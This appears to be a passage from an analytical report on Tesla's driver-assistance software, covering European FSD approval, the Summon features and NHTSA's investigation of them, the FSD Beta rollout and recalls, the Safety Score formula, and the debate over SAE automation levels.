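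Some of that evidence was indirect. According to a Reuters investigation summarised in The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, Tesla gave regulators a comparison of FSD cars driven by its own professional engineers and ordinary owners' cars driven manually. The FSD sample covered tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, against hundreds of millions for the manually driven cars. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that this gap made it impossible to compare crash rates. Tesla instead compared honking, turn-signal use and hard braking, some of which the researchers considered poor indicators of danger. In the fine print, Tesla acknowledged its results were not "causal estimates".

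The difference between the drivers seems at least as serious as the difference in mileage. Engineers who know they are testing a system probably brake and signal differently from owners driving to work, whatever the software does.

RDW denied that Tesla had misled it. The authority had relied partly on Tesla's data but also did its own research, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*. Its data experts had also reviewed the statistical analysis. RDW withheld some details because they were commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check how much weight it gave each part.

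The record since the approval could be more informative. If Dutch owners had driven their roughly 15 million miles by June without a crash, the rule of three would put the crash rate below 0.2 per million miles, a good result for a mix of city streets and motorways. But RDW reported only that there had been no "relevant" incidents, so it isn't yet clear that there were no crashes.

### Pressure on the regulators

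Tesla pushed hard for the approval. In November 2025 it called on owners to contact RDW. RDW replied that the two had agreed on a schedule, and that Tesla was expected to show in February 2026 that the system met the requirements. In emails obtained by Reuters, a Tesla representative described the process as "mission critical" to the company's management. Tesla also disputed a €365,000 invoice for five months of RDW's work, and RDW then proposed a less thorough review. RDW says it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently.

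The campaign went beyond the Netherlands. Musk wrote that the delay in France "will result in deaths", and Tesla owners flooded the French transport minister's page with comments and sent emails to the Swedish and Norwegian transport ministries. Norway's road authority answered that it does not approve systems because they are popular. Tesla had a commercial reason to hurry, since it considered European approval decisive for reviving its sales there, according to Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*.

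This evidence shows that RDW was under strong pressure, but not that the pressure changed its decision. RDW still took more than 18 months and approved the system after the February target. The most troubling detail is that it offered to review less after a dispute over the bill, though how much this matters depends on which tests it offered to drop.

### The countries that followed and those that objected

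Other EU countries could recognise the Dutch approval without repeating all the tests. Denmark did so on 10 June 2026, and on 15 June Belgium became the fifth country to allow the system, according to electrive's *Tesla secures first European approval for 'FSD (Supervised)' driver assistance system* (2026). The Belgian authorities had access to all of RDW's test data and decided that a shorter test phase was enough. By early November Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia had also recognised the approval, and Finland and Italy had done so by the end of the month. Motori Magazine's *Tesla guida assistita, voto UE rinviato al 15 dicembre* puts the total at twelve countries, including the Netherlands.

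Officials disagreed about what they had seen. Frank Schack Rasmussen of the Danish road authority was impressed by how the system handled rush-hour traffic in Copenhagen. Jukka Juhola of the Finnish transport agency asked his colleagues whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads. Officials also asked how the system would deal with moose. Finland later allowed the system anyway.

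The most persistent objection was that drivers could tell the car to exceed the speed limit by as much as 50%. A Swedish official was surprised that it could exceed the limit at all, and Sweden's Transport Administration argued that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed this ability. France raised similar concerns about speeding and attention and said it would not authorise the system as it stood. Road safety organisations in Belgium reported problems in 30 km/h zones, according to Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită*.

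ETSC also objected to the procedure, warning in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could open European cities and rural roads to hands-off driving on the basis of one national approval. In September it urged regulators to reject the system because of the speed function.

### What Tesla gave up in the autumn

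Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval, but its support was important for a vote. Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval across the EU in early October, while Tesla offered to rename the product. Germany had called the name Full Self-Driving misleading. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla switched to Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but kept Full Self-Driving in the United States.

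On 3 November RDW approved an update with the new name and a maximum speed margin of 10%. In a 30 km/h zone the car could previously go 45 km/h and can now go 33. The margin returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, and Tesla turned other speed functions off by default, though UA.News notes that RDW did not specify which. The driver must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, according to Ámbito's *La Unión Europea define el 15 de diciembre si aprueba el sistema*. On 16 November RDW announced that it had approved further changes to the warnings for inattentive drivers and to the measures against misuse.

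The smaller margin falls short of what Sweden had asked for, since the car can still break the speed limit on the driver's instruction. The margin also depends on the software recognising the limit correctly. If the car misreads a sign or misses a temporary limit at roadworks, 10% over the limit it has recognised may be far more than 10% over the real one.

Tesla itself requested the November changes, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Tesla had pushed for a quick approval for commercial reasons, and for commercial reasons it now favoured stricter limits, because it needed the votes of governments that objected to the old ones. In April 2019 no American authority had been able to bargain with Tesla over the lane-change confirmation.

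### The vote in Brussels

The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, in which all the member states are represented, makes the decision for the whole EU. It discussed the Dutch request in June and October 2026 without voting. The Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December, as Cyprus Mail's *EU delays meeting on Tesla's assisted self-driving system* (2026) reported, and the draft agenda mentions a "possible vote" for the first time.

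The outcome was undecided at the beginning of December. The twelve countries that allow the system have a little under 30% of the EU's population, by a rough count, and Germany would bring the total to about 47%. If Spain and Poland also voted in favour, the proposal would have 15 countries and just over the required 65%, even without France. But a country that recognises the Dutch approval doesn't have to vote for the extension, and Germany has promised to vote for it without allowing the system itself.

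Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission was preparing a draft decision and said in a letter that further technical changes were necessary before any EU-wide approval. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. The committee can continue discussing the request and postpone the decision until 2027. A formal rejection would end the national approvals, though Ámbito notes an exception for vehicles built under the approval while it was valid.

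## Summoning a parked car with nobody inside

A person using Tesla's Summon stands outside the car, so if it makes a mistake, they can only stop it, not take the wheel as a driver could. Tesla has released three versions. The first, from 2016, moves the car straight into or out of a parking space. Smart Summon (2019) steers it through a car park to the user, and Actually Smart Summon (2024) does the same with cameras instead of ultrasonic sensors.

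### A tap to start and a tap to stop

Summon arrived in January 2016 with version 7.1, which also capped Autosteer's speed. The car could open a garage door, drive in and shut itself down. It had to start within 39 feet of its final position, according to Electrek's *From 39 feet to 3,000 miles in 2 years* (2016), and Digital Trends reported that the user had to stand within 10 feet of the car. According to SiliconANGLE (2016), Tesla told owners to use the feature only on flat driveways on private property. Musk called Summon a baby step and predicted that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles could summon a car from New York, but almost eleven years later the longest trip listed in Tesla's manual is 1,558 feet.

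At first, the user tapped a button on the phone or key fob to start the car moving and tapped again to stop it. Consumer Reports tried this with its own Model S, which moved at about 1 mph. The car hit a duffel bag and a bicycle that the testers had put in its way. When they closed the phone app, the car kept moving. One tester could not stop it in time and damaged a wheel on a kerb in his garage.

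Consumer Reports considered the risk low but unnecessary, and asked for a dead man's switch, a control that works only while someone holds it down. Lawnmowers and BMW's remote parking already used them. Tesla agreed about four weeks after the launch, and from then on the user had to keep a finger on the phone screen or the car would stop.

Tesla said at the time that customers had already used Summon "hundreds of thousands of times safely and successfully". That number was weak evidence that the stop control worked reliably, because owners who never had to stop the car in a hurry would not have discovered how unreliable it was. Consumer Reports discovered the fault by testing one car with some household objects.

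Tesla seems to have loosened the rule again later. Talsem's *Autopilot Summon Tesla Model Y*, a vendor's copy of an older manual, describes a setting that let owners press the button once and release it. The setting still appears in Tesla's *Summon*, a more recent manual, with a note that continuous pressing is always required.

### Smart Summon in 2019

Early in 2019, Tesla gave some owners a trial version called Enhanced Summon. It worked with the phone up to 150 feet from the car. Tesla's release notes, which Not Tesla App's *Update 2019.4.2* (2019) reproduces, restricted it to car parks and driveways. Electrek (2019) pointed out that a user could probably start it with the car out of sight. Some owners soon tried it on public roads, as Electrek's *Watch Tesla owner ‘summon’ his Model 3 from down the road* reported.

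Tesla released the feature more widely as Smart Summon in late September 2019. The car could now reverse out of its space, turn corners and steer around obstacles to reach the user's phone or a pin on a map. It moved only while the user held the button. In its *Smart Summon* manual, Tesla set the range at 213 feet and warned that the car did not recognise the direction of traffic and might not anticipate crossing vehicles. The user therefore had to watch for both from across the car park.

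The Singapore edition of Tesla's *Smart Summon* had a range of 6 metres, or about 20 feet. Tesla therefore chose the longer range elsewhere, and could have started with a short one and extended it as evidence came in.

Tesla advertised that the car would find its owner "anywhere in a parking lot. Really." Within days, owners had posted videos of one Tesla hitting a garage wall and another being hit by a reversing car, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The Associated Press (2019) reported that NHTSA contacted Tesla and gathered information but stopped short of a formal investigation. Musk called Summon "probably our most viral feature ever" in a tweet quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2019).

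Consumer Reports tested Smart Summon for several days at its own facility and in public car parks. Engadget's *Consumer Reports finds Tesla's Smart Summon 'glitchy'* (2019) recounted that the car wandered "like a drunken or distracted driver" and sometimes veered into the opposite lane. The car also drove the wrong way down a one-way lane. According to Business Insider, the testers found that it drove conservatively, which they thought was good for safety. Gardner Business Media's *Consumer Reports Pans Tesla’s Automated Valet* noted that, when the feature worked properly, the car stopped for pedestrians and slowed for cross traffic.

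In one test, the car mistook the car park for a public road and stopped, so the tester had to walk over and move it. Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports said customers were getting "the chance to participate in a kind of science experiment", according to GearBrain (2019). The mistaken stop suggests that Tesla had tried to enforce a location limit in software, which it had not done for Autosteer.

Tesla had a financial reason to release Smart Summon in this state, because it was recording part of customers' FSD payments as revenue when it added features, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

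### A longer range, with cameras only

In October 2022 Tesla stopped fitting ultrasonic sensors to the Model 3 and Model Y, as part of a wider move to cameras alone. New cars came without either version of Summon, according to Not a Tesla App. The feature returned in September 2024 as Actually Smart Summon, which navigates by camera, InsideEVs reported. Tesla kept a straight-line mode and named it Dumb Summon.

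The table compares the three versions. The ranges and restrictions come mostly from Tesla's manuals. The Smart Summon speed comes from a report by Teslarati, a Tesla news site, based on an owner's video.

| | Summon (2016) | Smart Summon (2019) | Actually Smart Summon (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Straight in or out, up to 39 feet | Around corners and obstacles, up to 475 feet | Around corners and obstacles, up to 1,558 feet |
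| Distance from user | 10 feet at launch | 213 feet | 279 feet |
| Top speed | About 1 mph | About 4 mph | 6 mph, then 8 mph from May 2026 on the newest hardware |
| Control | Tap to start and stop, soon replaced by holding a button | Hold to move, release to stop | Hold to move, release to stop |
| Sensors | Ultrasonic sensors | Ultrasonic sensors, cameras, GPS | Cameras, GPS |
| Permitted places | Flat private driveways | Private car parks and driveways | Private car parks and driveways; disabled on public roads |

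Actually Smart Summon stops the car in stages as it gets too far from the phone. The car slows to 3 mph beyond 279 feet and pauses beyond 328 feet, and the session ends beyond 345 feet. In April 2026, a Teslarati writer summoned his car in heavy rain. It drove the wrong way, went out of range and stopped in the middle of the car park, so he had to run across to fetch it.

### Supervising on foot

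A driver in the seat has mirrors, windows on every side and a brake pedal, while a user on foot sees only one or two sides of the car. From 279 feet away, a Tesla seen head-on looks narrower than a thumb held at arm's length, so it is very hard to judge whether its bumper will clear a post.

In the Smart Summon manual, Tesla told users that they must keep a clear line of sight to the car and did not need to look at the app. The newer feature, called Actually Smart Summon, shows live pictures in the app from some of the car's cameras. In its manual, Tesla says a direct line of sight is "recommended" during the manoeuvre, but still lists a clear line of sight among the conditions for starting. The pictures can show users something that the car's body hides, but users aren't watching the car park while they look at a phone.

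The user also needs time to stop the car. Tesla warns of a "slight delay" between releasing the button and the car stopping. The delay depends on the connection, and Tesla doesn't say how long it is. Suppose the user takes one second to react and the signal takes half a second to arrive. At 8 mph, or 11.7 feet per second, the car would travel 17.6 feet, about the length of a parking space, before it began to brake.

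With the same assumptions, the distance is 13.2 feet at 6 mph, 8.8 feet at 4 mph and 2.2 feet at 1 mph. If a child runs out from between two parked cars 10 feet ahead of a Tesla moving at 8 mph, the user cannot react in time to prevent a collision, so the software has to brake. Even at 1 mph, a user who reacts only once the car starts to reverse towards a bollard two feet behind it will be too late.

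Users can let go of the button early, and Tesla tells them to anticipate when they will need to stop the car. But to do that, they have to predict the software's mistakes, including failures to detect obstacles that they may not be able to see themselves.

### Investigation PE24033

On 6 January 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24033), the first stage of a defect investigation, covering an estimated 2,585,000 Teslas with FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document, reports four crashes in which Actually Smart Summon failed to detect posts or parked vehicles, and 12 complaints about similar crashes with the older Smart Summon. In several cases, users said they had too little time to react, given what they could see or how long the car took to stop after they released the button. NHTSA planned to examine the top speed, the line-of-sight requirements, the delay in the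 app and the restrictions on public roads.

NHTSA also noted that Tesla had not reported any Summon crashes under the Standing General Order, which requires carmakers to report crashes involving driving automation on publicly accessible roads. Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla feature that allows drivers to summon parked cars using their phones*, described this as an alleged compliance failure. NHTSA did not call it a violation, and crashes on private property may fall outside the order. Still, the agency had to rely on complaints and news reports to discover the problem.

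NHTSA had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, when it closed the case on 3 April 2026. It listed 142 of the incidents under reports from Tesla. Nobody had reported an injury, and no crash had set off an airbag or required a tow truck. The agency wrote in its closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), that "a fraction of 1%" of millions of sessions had involved an incident.

The feature probably looks worse from that wording than from the numbers. If "millions" means at least two million, 159 incidents amount to at most one in about 12,600 sessions. But the count comes from complaints, and an owner who scrapes a bumper may not complain, so the true rate of minor damage could be many times higher. Injuries are harder to overlook, so the absence of reported injuries is better evidence than the low count of incidents.

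Most incidents happened early in a session, often while the car was manoeuvring close to something. Cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring vehicles and short bollards. NHTSA found that the app did not give users in these incidents a complete view around the car, which made it harder for them to tell whether it was about to hit something. Judging by the arithmetic for 1 mph, a better view would help only if the user saw the obstacle before the car moved.

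In two other crashes, the software failed to detect that snow was covering the forward cameras, and the cars drove on through snowy car parks and hit unoccupied vehicles. The users were supposed to catch the software's errors, but neither stopped the car, even though the blocked camera was visible in the app. In a third case, a car drove into the arm of a garage gate, and the user didn't stop it either.

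Tesla sent out six software updates during the investigation. Four in January 2025 improved the detection of blocked cameras, one in February improved the car's response to moving gates, and one in November added object detection from a second neural network. Tesla had the first two updates ready nine days after the investigation opened.

As NHTSA describes them, all six updates improved what the software could detect. None gave the user a fuller view or a faster way to stop the car, although reaction time and line of sight had been the agency's main concerns at the start. The closing document doesn't include a measurement of the app's delay or a finding on whether the top speed was reasonable.

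Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had found the updates adequate. NHTSA itself was more cautious. It closed the case without a recall, citing the low frequency and severity of the incidents, but added that closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist" and reserved the right to act later.

### Faster after the investigation

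Later in April 2026, Tesla replaced the software that NHTSA had been looking at. The new version of Actually Smart Summon used the same model as FSD and the robotaxis, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Summon got insanely good in FSD v14.3.2* (2026). The writer who had chased his car through the rain tried the new version twice in a fairly empty car park, and it worked both times.

In May, about six weeks after the case closed, Tesla raised the top speed from 6 to 8 mph on cars with its newest hardware. Electrek's *Tesla increases Actually Smart Summon speed by 33% in new FSD update* (2026) calculated that the change saves about six seconds over 200 feet. Under the assumptions above, the higher speed also adds 4.4 feet to the distance the car travels before a user can make it brake. It raises the energy of an impact by 78%, because energy grows with the square of speed. The new model may well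 be better at avoiding obstacles, but the record that NHTSA reviewed came from earlier software at a lower speed, so it can't show that the new software is as safe at 8 mph.

Even so, Summon is the strongest example in favor of releasing a feature in steps and fixing problems as they appear. The car moves slowly, and the user can usually make it safe by letting go of a button. Most mistakes result in a repair bill, and Tesla fixed several specific faults within weeks. A rule that kept Summon off the market until it could avoid every minor collision would have been hard to justify. But the dead man's switch was a simple, known safeguard that Tesla could have included from the start.

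The argument gets much weaker as speed rises. At 70 mph a car covers 103 feet in a second and has about 77 times as much kinetic energy as at 8 mph. A driver on a motorway cannot make the car safe by letting go, and stopping in a traffic lane can cause a crash. If a carmaker relies on customers to find faults at that speed, it may first learn of a fault from a fatal crash.

Millions of sessions also amount to very little driving. If two million sessions averaged 200 feet each, the cars covered about 76,000 miles. Even if nobody was injured over that distance, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 40 injuries per million miles. That limit is more than 100 times the rate of accidents of any kind that Tesla reported for Autopilot in early 2019, so Summon's record is almost no evidence of whether similar software is safe on the road.

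NHTSA was also investigating a similar camera problem in FSD when it closed the Summon case. The agency was concerned that the software failed to warn drivers when sun glare or fog blinded the cameras. Electrek reported nine crashes in that investigation, with one death and one injury. The investigation covered 3.2 million vehicles and had reached engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall.

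## City streets: from a thousand testers to every buyer

The Tesla that ran a stop sign in Key Largo in 2019 had no feature for stopping at one. Tesla released one, called Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, to owners in its early-access programme on 16 April 2020, and released it widely about a week later (Teslarati, 2020). It worked with cruise control or Autosteer and was Tesla's first significant feature for junctions.

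### Permission to pass a green light

At first the car slowed for every traffic light it detected, including green ones. The release notes in Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.12.6* describe a red stop line on the display. The car stopped at that line unless the driver pulled the Autopilot stalk or briefly pressed the accelerator to confirm it was safe to continue.

Tesla relaxed this requirement in two steps. In June 2020 it let early-access cars follow another vehicle through a green light without the driver's confirmation, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla updates Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control for green lights*. At the start of October it dropped the need for a vehicle ahead. According to release notes quoted by autoevolution, the car would now continue by itself "in some situations" if its path through the junction was straight. The car still could not turn. Tesla's manual, *Traffic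 Light and Stop Sign Control*, also requires the car to detect hands on the wheel. Electrek (2020) pointed out that Tesla had removed the confirmation for lane changes in much the same way.

In April, a car that misidentified a red light as green would still have stopped, because it stopped for both. By October, the same error could take it across the junction unless the driver braked. But requiring drivers to confirm also had drawbacks. A car that brakes for a green light surprises the driver behind, and drivers may start to confirm out of habit, as with lane changes. The June step was a sensible compromise, since a car ahead that is already crossing is some evidence that the light is green.

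### Why city streets are harder

On a highway with ramps, a car can handle much of the driving by staying in its lane and keeping its distance from the car ahead. City streets have crossing and oncoming traffic, cyclists, pedestrians, parked cars that can hide children, and junctions where the lane markings stop.

The car also has to predict what other people will do. An oncoming car at 40 mph covers 293 feet during a five-second left turn, so the software has to judge that car's distance and speed from that far away and guess whether it will slow down or turn. A pedestrian at the kerb may be about to cross or waiting for a bus.

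Supervision also gets harder. A driver approaching a crossing cannot see whether the software has detected the pedestrian, and finds out only when the car slows or fails to. By then, the driver may have only a second or two to react.

### Networks that see and code that decides

Until version 12 in 2024, Tesla's city software worked in two stages. Neural networks, which learn from examples, turned the camera images into a description of where the lanes ran, what the nearby objects were and how fast they were moving. A planning stage, largely code written by engineers, then used that description to choose a path and a speed.

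An error in the first stage can produce a bad decision in the second even if the written code is sound. This happened in October 2021, according to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). A lost connection between the car's two computer chips made the video networks on one chip run less consistently, and they reported negative velocities for other vehicles. The car then issued collision warnings or applied emergency braking for no reason.

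Written code is readable, so an engineer can find the rule behind a manoeuvre and change it, and a regulator can ask what the rule is. But somebody has to foresee each situation for the code to handle it, and city streets produce a great many.

### From a handful of drivers to about 400,000

Tesla released the FSD Beta, which could also handle turns and city junctions, to a few selected owners on 20 October 2020. On an earnings call in January 2021, Musk said there were "almost 1,000" testers (Tesla North, *Tesla Has Almost 1,000 FSD Beta Testers Says Elon Musk*, 2021). Other owners, some of whom had paid $10,000 for FSD, watched the testers' videos and demanded access. Fortune (2021) reported that Musk was promising a button that would let every American FSD customer opt in by the end of September.

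When Tesla added a button for requesting FSD Beta, it required a minimum Safety Score for access. Tesla's *Q4 and FY2021 Update* and *How Tesla's FSD Beta Has Expanded Over Time* (Armstrong, 2023) show that the number of testers then rose quickly.

| Date | Drivers or cars with the FSD Beta |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | A handful |
| January 2021 | Almost 1,000 |
| July to September 2021 | About 2,000 |
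| Late October 2021 | 11,704 |
| January 2022 | Nearly 60,000 |
| September 2022 | 160,000 |
| December 2022 | 285,000 |
| January 2023 | About 400,000 |

The beta expanded to Canada in March 2022. In November 2022, Tesla dropped the Safety Score requirement and opened the beta to every buyer in the United States and Canada. Tesla's *Q4 and FY 2022 Update* reported that nearly all of these buyers had it. The release also allowed Tesla to count $324 million as revenue.

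Running the beta on more cars reveals rare faults sooner but also exposes more people to them. If a fault appears once in a million miles and each car drives 500 miles a month with the beta, a thousand cars would encounter it about once every two months, while 400,000 cars would encounter it 200 times a month.

The false braking of October 2021 supports the case for using the beta to find faults. Tesla released the faulty version late on a Saturday and had complaints by Sunday morning. It cancelled the update where it could, switched off emergency braking on affected cars or restored older software, and reproduced the fault the same evening. It released a corrected version on Monday. By the end of the week all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had it, and Tesla knew of no crashes. But customers had found the fault on public roads, in a version that had passed Tesla's own testing.

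The main ethical objection, which Vice made, was that owners had opted in to the test but the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers around them had not. Consumer Reports' safety experts raised the same concern in *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*. The objection applies to any test on public roads, even one with trained drivers, but it carries more weight against Tesla because its test drivers were untrained.

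In Tesla's *TSLA Q4 2022 Earnings Call*, Musk defended the wide release by citing about 100 million miles of FSD driving outside highways and published data that, he said, clearly showed an improvement in safety. But the chart of miles per accident that Tesla gave its shareholders that quarter has three lines, for Teslas using Autopilot technology, Teslas not using it and the American average. It has no separate line for the FSD Beta or for city streets, and it stops at the third quarter of 2022, before the wide release. Outsiders could not use it to check whether the beta was safe enough for the 240,000 drivers who joined after September.

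### The Safety Score

From the autumn of 2021, Tesla rationed access with a score out of 100, calculated from data that the car recorded. It published the inputs and the formula. The original version had five inputs:

- *F*, the number of forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles
- *B*, hard braking: the time spent braking at more than 0.3 g (0.3 times the acceleration of gravity), as a percentage of the time spent braking at more than 0.1 g
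- *T*, aggressive turning: the time spent cornering at more than 0.4 g, as a percentage of the time above 0.2 g
- *U*, unsafe following: the time spent less than one second behind the vehicle ahead, as a percentage of the time spent less than three seconds behind it
- *D*, which is 1 if Autopilot had shut itself off because the driver ignored repeated warnings, and otherwise 0

Tesla combined them into a predicted number of collisions per million miles, *P*, and converted that into a score. With rounded constants:

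*P* = 0.683 × 1.0145^*F* × 1.1273^*B* × 1.0196^*T* × 1.0014^*U* × 1.3172^*D*

Score = 115.38 − 22.53 × *P*

A driver with zero on every input to the formula has a *P* of 0.683 and scores 100. Tesla first admitted drivers with a perfect score and had lowered the requirement to 80 by September 2022. A score of 80 corresponds to a *P* of 1.57, so Tesla was then admitting drivers whose predicted collision rate, by its formula, was 2.3 times that of the first group.

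The formula mostly measured how smoothly people drove by themselves. Supervising software is a different skill that takes sustained attention while nothing happens, and only *D* had much to do with that. A driver who ignored the warnings until Autopilot shut off, but was otherwise perfect, still scored 95 for the day. Braking hard for 2.3% of braking time lowered the score by the same amount. The score could also reward the wrong choice, since a driver who ran a late yellow light avoided the penalty for braking hard.

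The Safety Score was a fairly poor test of who would supervise well, and dropping it may have let in fewer dangerous supervisors than the formula would suggest. But it was Tesla's only test of the driver. It kept out the people with the worst records, gave applicants a reason to drive carefully for a while and slowed the expansion. Tesla could have replaced it with a more direct measure of supervision, such as how promptly a driver responded to Autopilot's warnings. Instead, a buyer could now get the beta by requesting it on the car's screen, though the car still checked the driver's attention.

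### Rolling stops as a setting

The first FSD Beta included a function that let the car roll through a stop sign. Tesla described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car could pass an all-way stop, a junction where every driver has to stop, at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
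3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

According to Claims Journal, the function appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop, and drivers got it by choosing a mode called "Assertive". Tesla's engineers had deliberately programmed the car to break the rule in certain conditions.

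Many human drivers roll through empty junctions, and a car that always stops dead may annoy the people behind it. Tesla had also limited rolling stops to fairly mild circumstances. But the fourth and fifth conditions depend on what the networks detect. If they miss a cyclist, the code treats the junction as empty and the car rolls through, which leaves the software and the driver less time to notice the cyclist than a full stop would. Whether cars may trade that time for smoother driving is for legislators to decide, and they had already required a full stop.

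The function was available for 15 months. NHTSA met Tesla about it on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. It disabled the function with an update in early February. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but this is only mildly reassuring because for most of those 15 months only a couple of thousand cars had the beta.

### The recall of February 2023

Two months after the beta reached every buyer, NHTSA asked for a much larger recall. It told Tesla on 25 January 2023 that it was concerned about the car's behaviour in four situations. Tesla listed them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023):

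- driving through certain junctions when the light had been yellow for some time
- not stopping for long enough at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was there
- adjusting its speed where the limit changed, either because of the signs it detected or because of the margin the driver had set
- going straight on from a lane reserved for turning

The recall covered 362,758 cars, every one in the country that had the beta or was about to get it. Fortune (2023) called it the most serious action yet against Tesla. NHTSA announced that the software "may cause crashes". Tesla wrote more mildly that the car could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" before some drivers intervened, and that this could raise the risk of a collision if they did not. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution". It had found 18 warranty claims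 that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. Musk objected to the word "recall" for a software update, calling it "anachronistic and just flat wrong" (Carsales, *Tesla recalls 362,000 vehicles*, 2023).

The remedy was another over-the-air update, which Tesla promised would "improve" how the car handled the four situations. The filing contains no measure of how often the faults occurred or how rare they had to become, so nobody could use it to judge whether the update had worked. Tesla did not have to withdraw the beta from any road or driver.

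In April 2024 NHTSA published *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the findings of its long investigation into Autopilot. The agency counted 60 FSD Beta crashes between August 2022 and August 2023, one of them fatal, and 15 earlier ones, none fatal, for a total of 75.

The number of cars more than doubled during the later period, and NHTSA collected the two sets of crashes in different ways, so the rise from 15 to 60 doesn't show that the software got worse. The table doesn't show how many of the 75 crashes the software caused, or the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The count is probably too low. NHTSA found that Tesla's cars mostly reported crashes in which an airbag or a similar device went off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. The recall came in the middle of the later period, so the figures can't show whether the update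 helped.

Traffic violations continued. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD, citing 58 incidents that included driving through red lights and on the wrong side of the road. Fourteen of the incidents were crashes, and 23 people were injured in all. Tesla had by then replaced the written code with a neural network, so these violations did not come from faults in the old rules.

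### Was the beta really Level 2?

Tesla's filing for the 2023 recall defines FSD Beta as a Level 2 feature whose driver "must constantly supervise" it. University of Miami law professor William Widen and Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Philip Koopman, who had also criticised the SAE levels, had disputed that label in September 2021. They argued in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) that the beta was a public test of a Level 4 system.

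Widen and Koopman relied on a clause in SAE's standard that bases the level on the maker's design intent, so a Level 4 feature under test does not become Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it. Tesla told buyers that it had designed FSD for "short and long distance trips with no action required" from the person in the driver's seat, which describes Level 4. Tesla also called its customers beta testers and picked them selectively, as one would for a trial. Even if Tesla expected the human to take over after a failure, Widen and Koopman argued, the system would be Level 3.

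Either level would have brought the beta under California's rules for autonomous vehicles. Tesla had a permit to test such vehicles with a driver, but only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees may do the testing. Owners driving their own cars did not qualify as designees, because a designee drives the manufacturer's car. Widen and Koopman concluded that Tesla was deploying the beta in the legal sense, rather than testing it, and needed a different permit that it did not appear to have requested.

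Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2021) published a similar argument based on the wording of California law instead of the SAE levels. The law covers technology with the "capability" to drive without a human's control or monitoring. According to this argument, FSD already had that capability but could not yet use it safely, which was why Tesla needed human drivers.

Tesla answered that its cars were not autonomous and needed an attentive human at all times, a position it also took in letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Tesla's description of FSD partly supports this, because it makes unsupervised use depend on future reliability and regulatory approval. One can read the description as covering two products, a Level 2 system on sale now and a driverless one that may replace it.

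The dispute therefore depends on whether the beta was an early version of the driverless system or a separate product. In 2021 Widen and Koopman had the better argument, since Tesla was selecting testers for software that it kept revising towards its stated goal of driverless cars. But if a long-term ambition is enough, almost any driver-assistance system from a company that hopes to build driverless cars could count as Level 4, however limited it is today. The standard offers no clear way to decide how close the company must be to achieving that ambition.

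After the wide release of November 2022, anyone could buy the beta, so it was harder to call it a test. If it was a Level 4 system, Tesla had now plainly deployed it. Widen and Koopman had also pointed out that Tesla would still be in trouble if it denied intending to build such a system, because the name Full Self-Driving would then mislead the people who paid for it.

On 5 January 2022 the California DMV told Tesla that it would "revisit" its decision to leave the beta outside the testing rules, Teslarati reported. Nearly 60,000 cars had the beta that month, and 160,000 had it by September. If the DMV had applied the rules, Tesla would have had to report system failures and crashes to the state, as Waymo, Cruise and Zoox already did.

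## One neural network for the whole drive, and taxis without a driver

The city-driving software that Tesla opened to every North American buyer in November 2022 used hand-written code to choose the car's path and speed. In version 12, which reached customers widely in March 2024, Tesla replaced that code with an end-to-end network, a single neural network trained to turn camera images into driving actions. Tesla said in its release notes that the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code, a figure outsiders can't check. The new method changed how Tesla finds and fixes faults.

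### From video to steering

The network takes in video from the car's eight cameras, the car's own speed and movement, and the route. It recalculates many times a second how to steer, accelerate and brake. It stops at a red light because drivers stopped in the clips that Tesla used to train it, so no engineer has to write a rule for that.

Tesla has not published its training method in full, but the standard technique is imitation learning. Each example pairs what the cameras recorded, *x*, with what the human driver did next, *a*. The network computes its own action, *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *θ* stands for its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes the weights to make the average gap between the two actions as small as possible. In a simple version with *N* examples, it minimises:

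(1/*N*) × Σ (*f*(*x*, *θ*) − *a*)²

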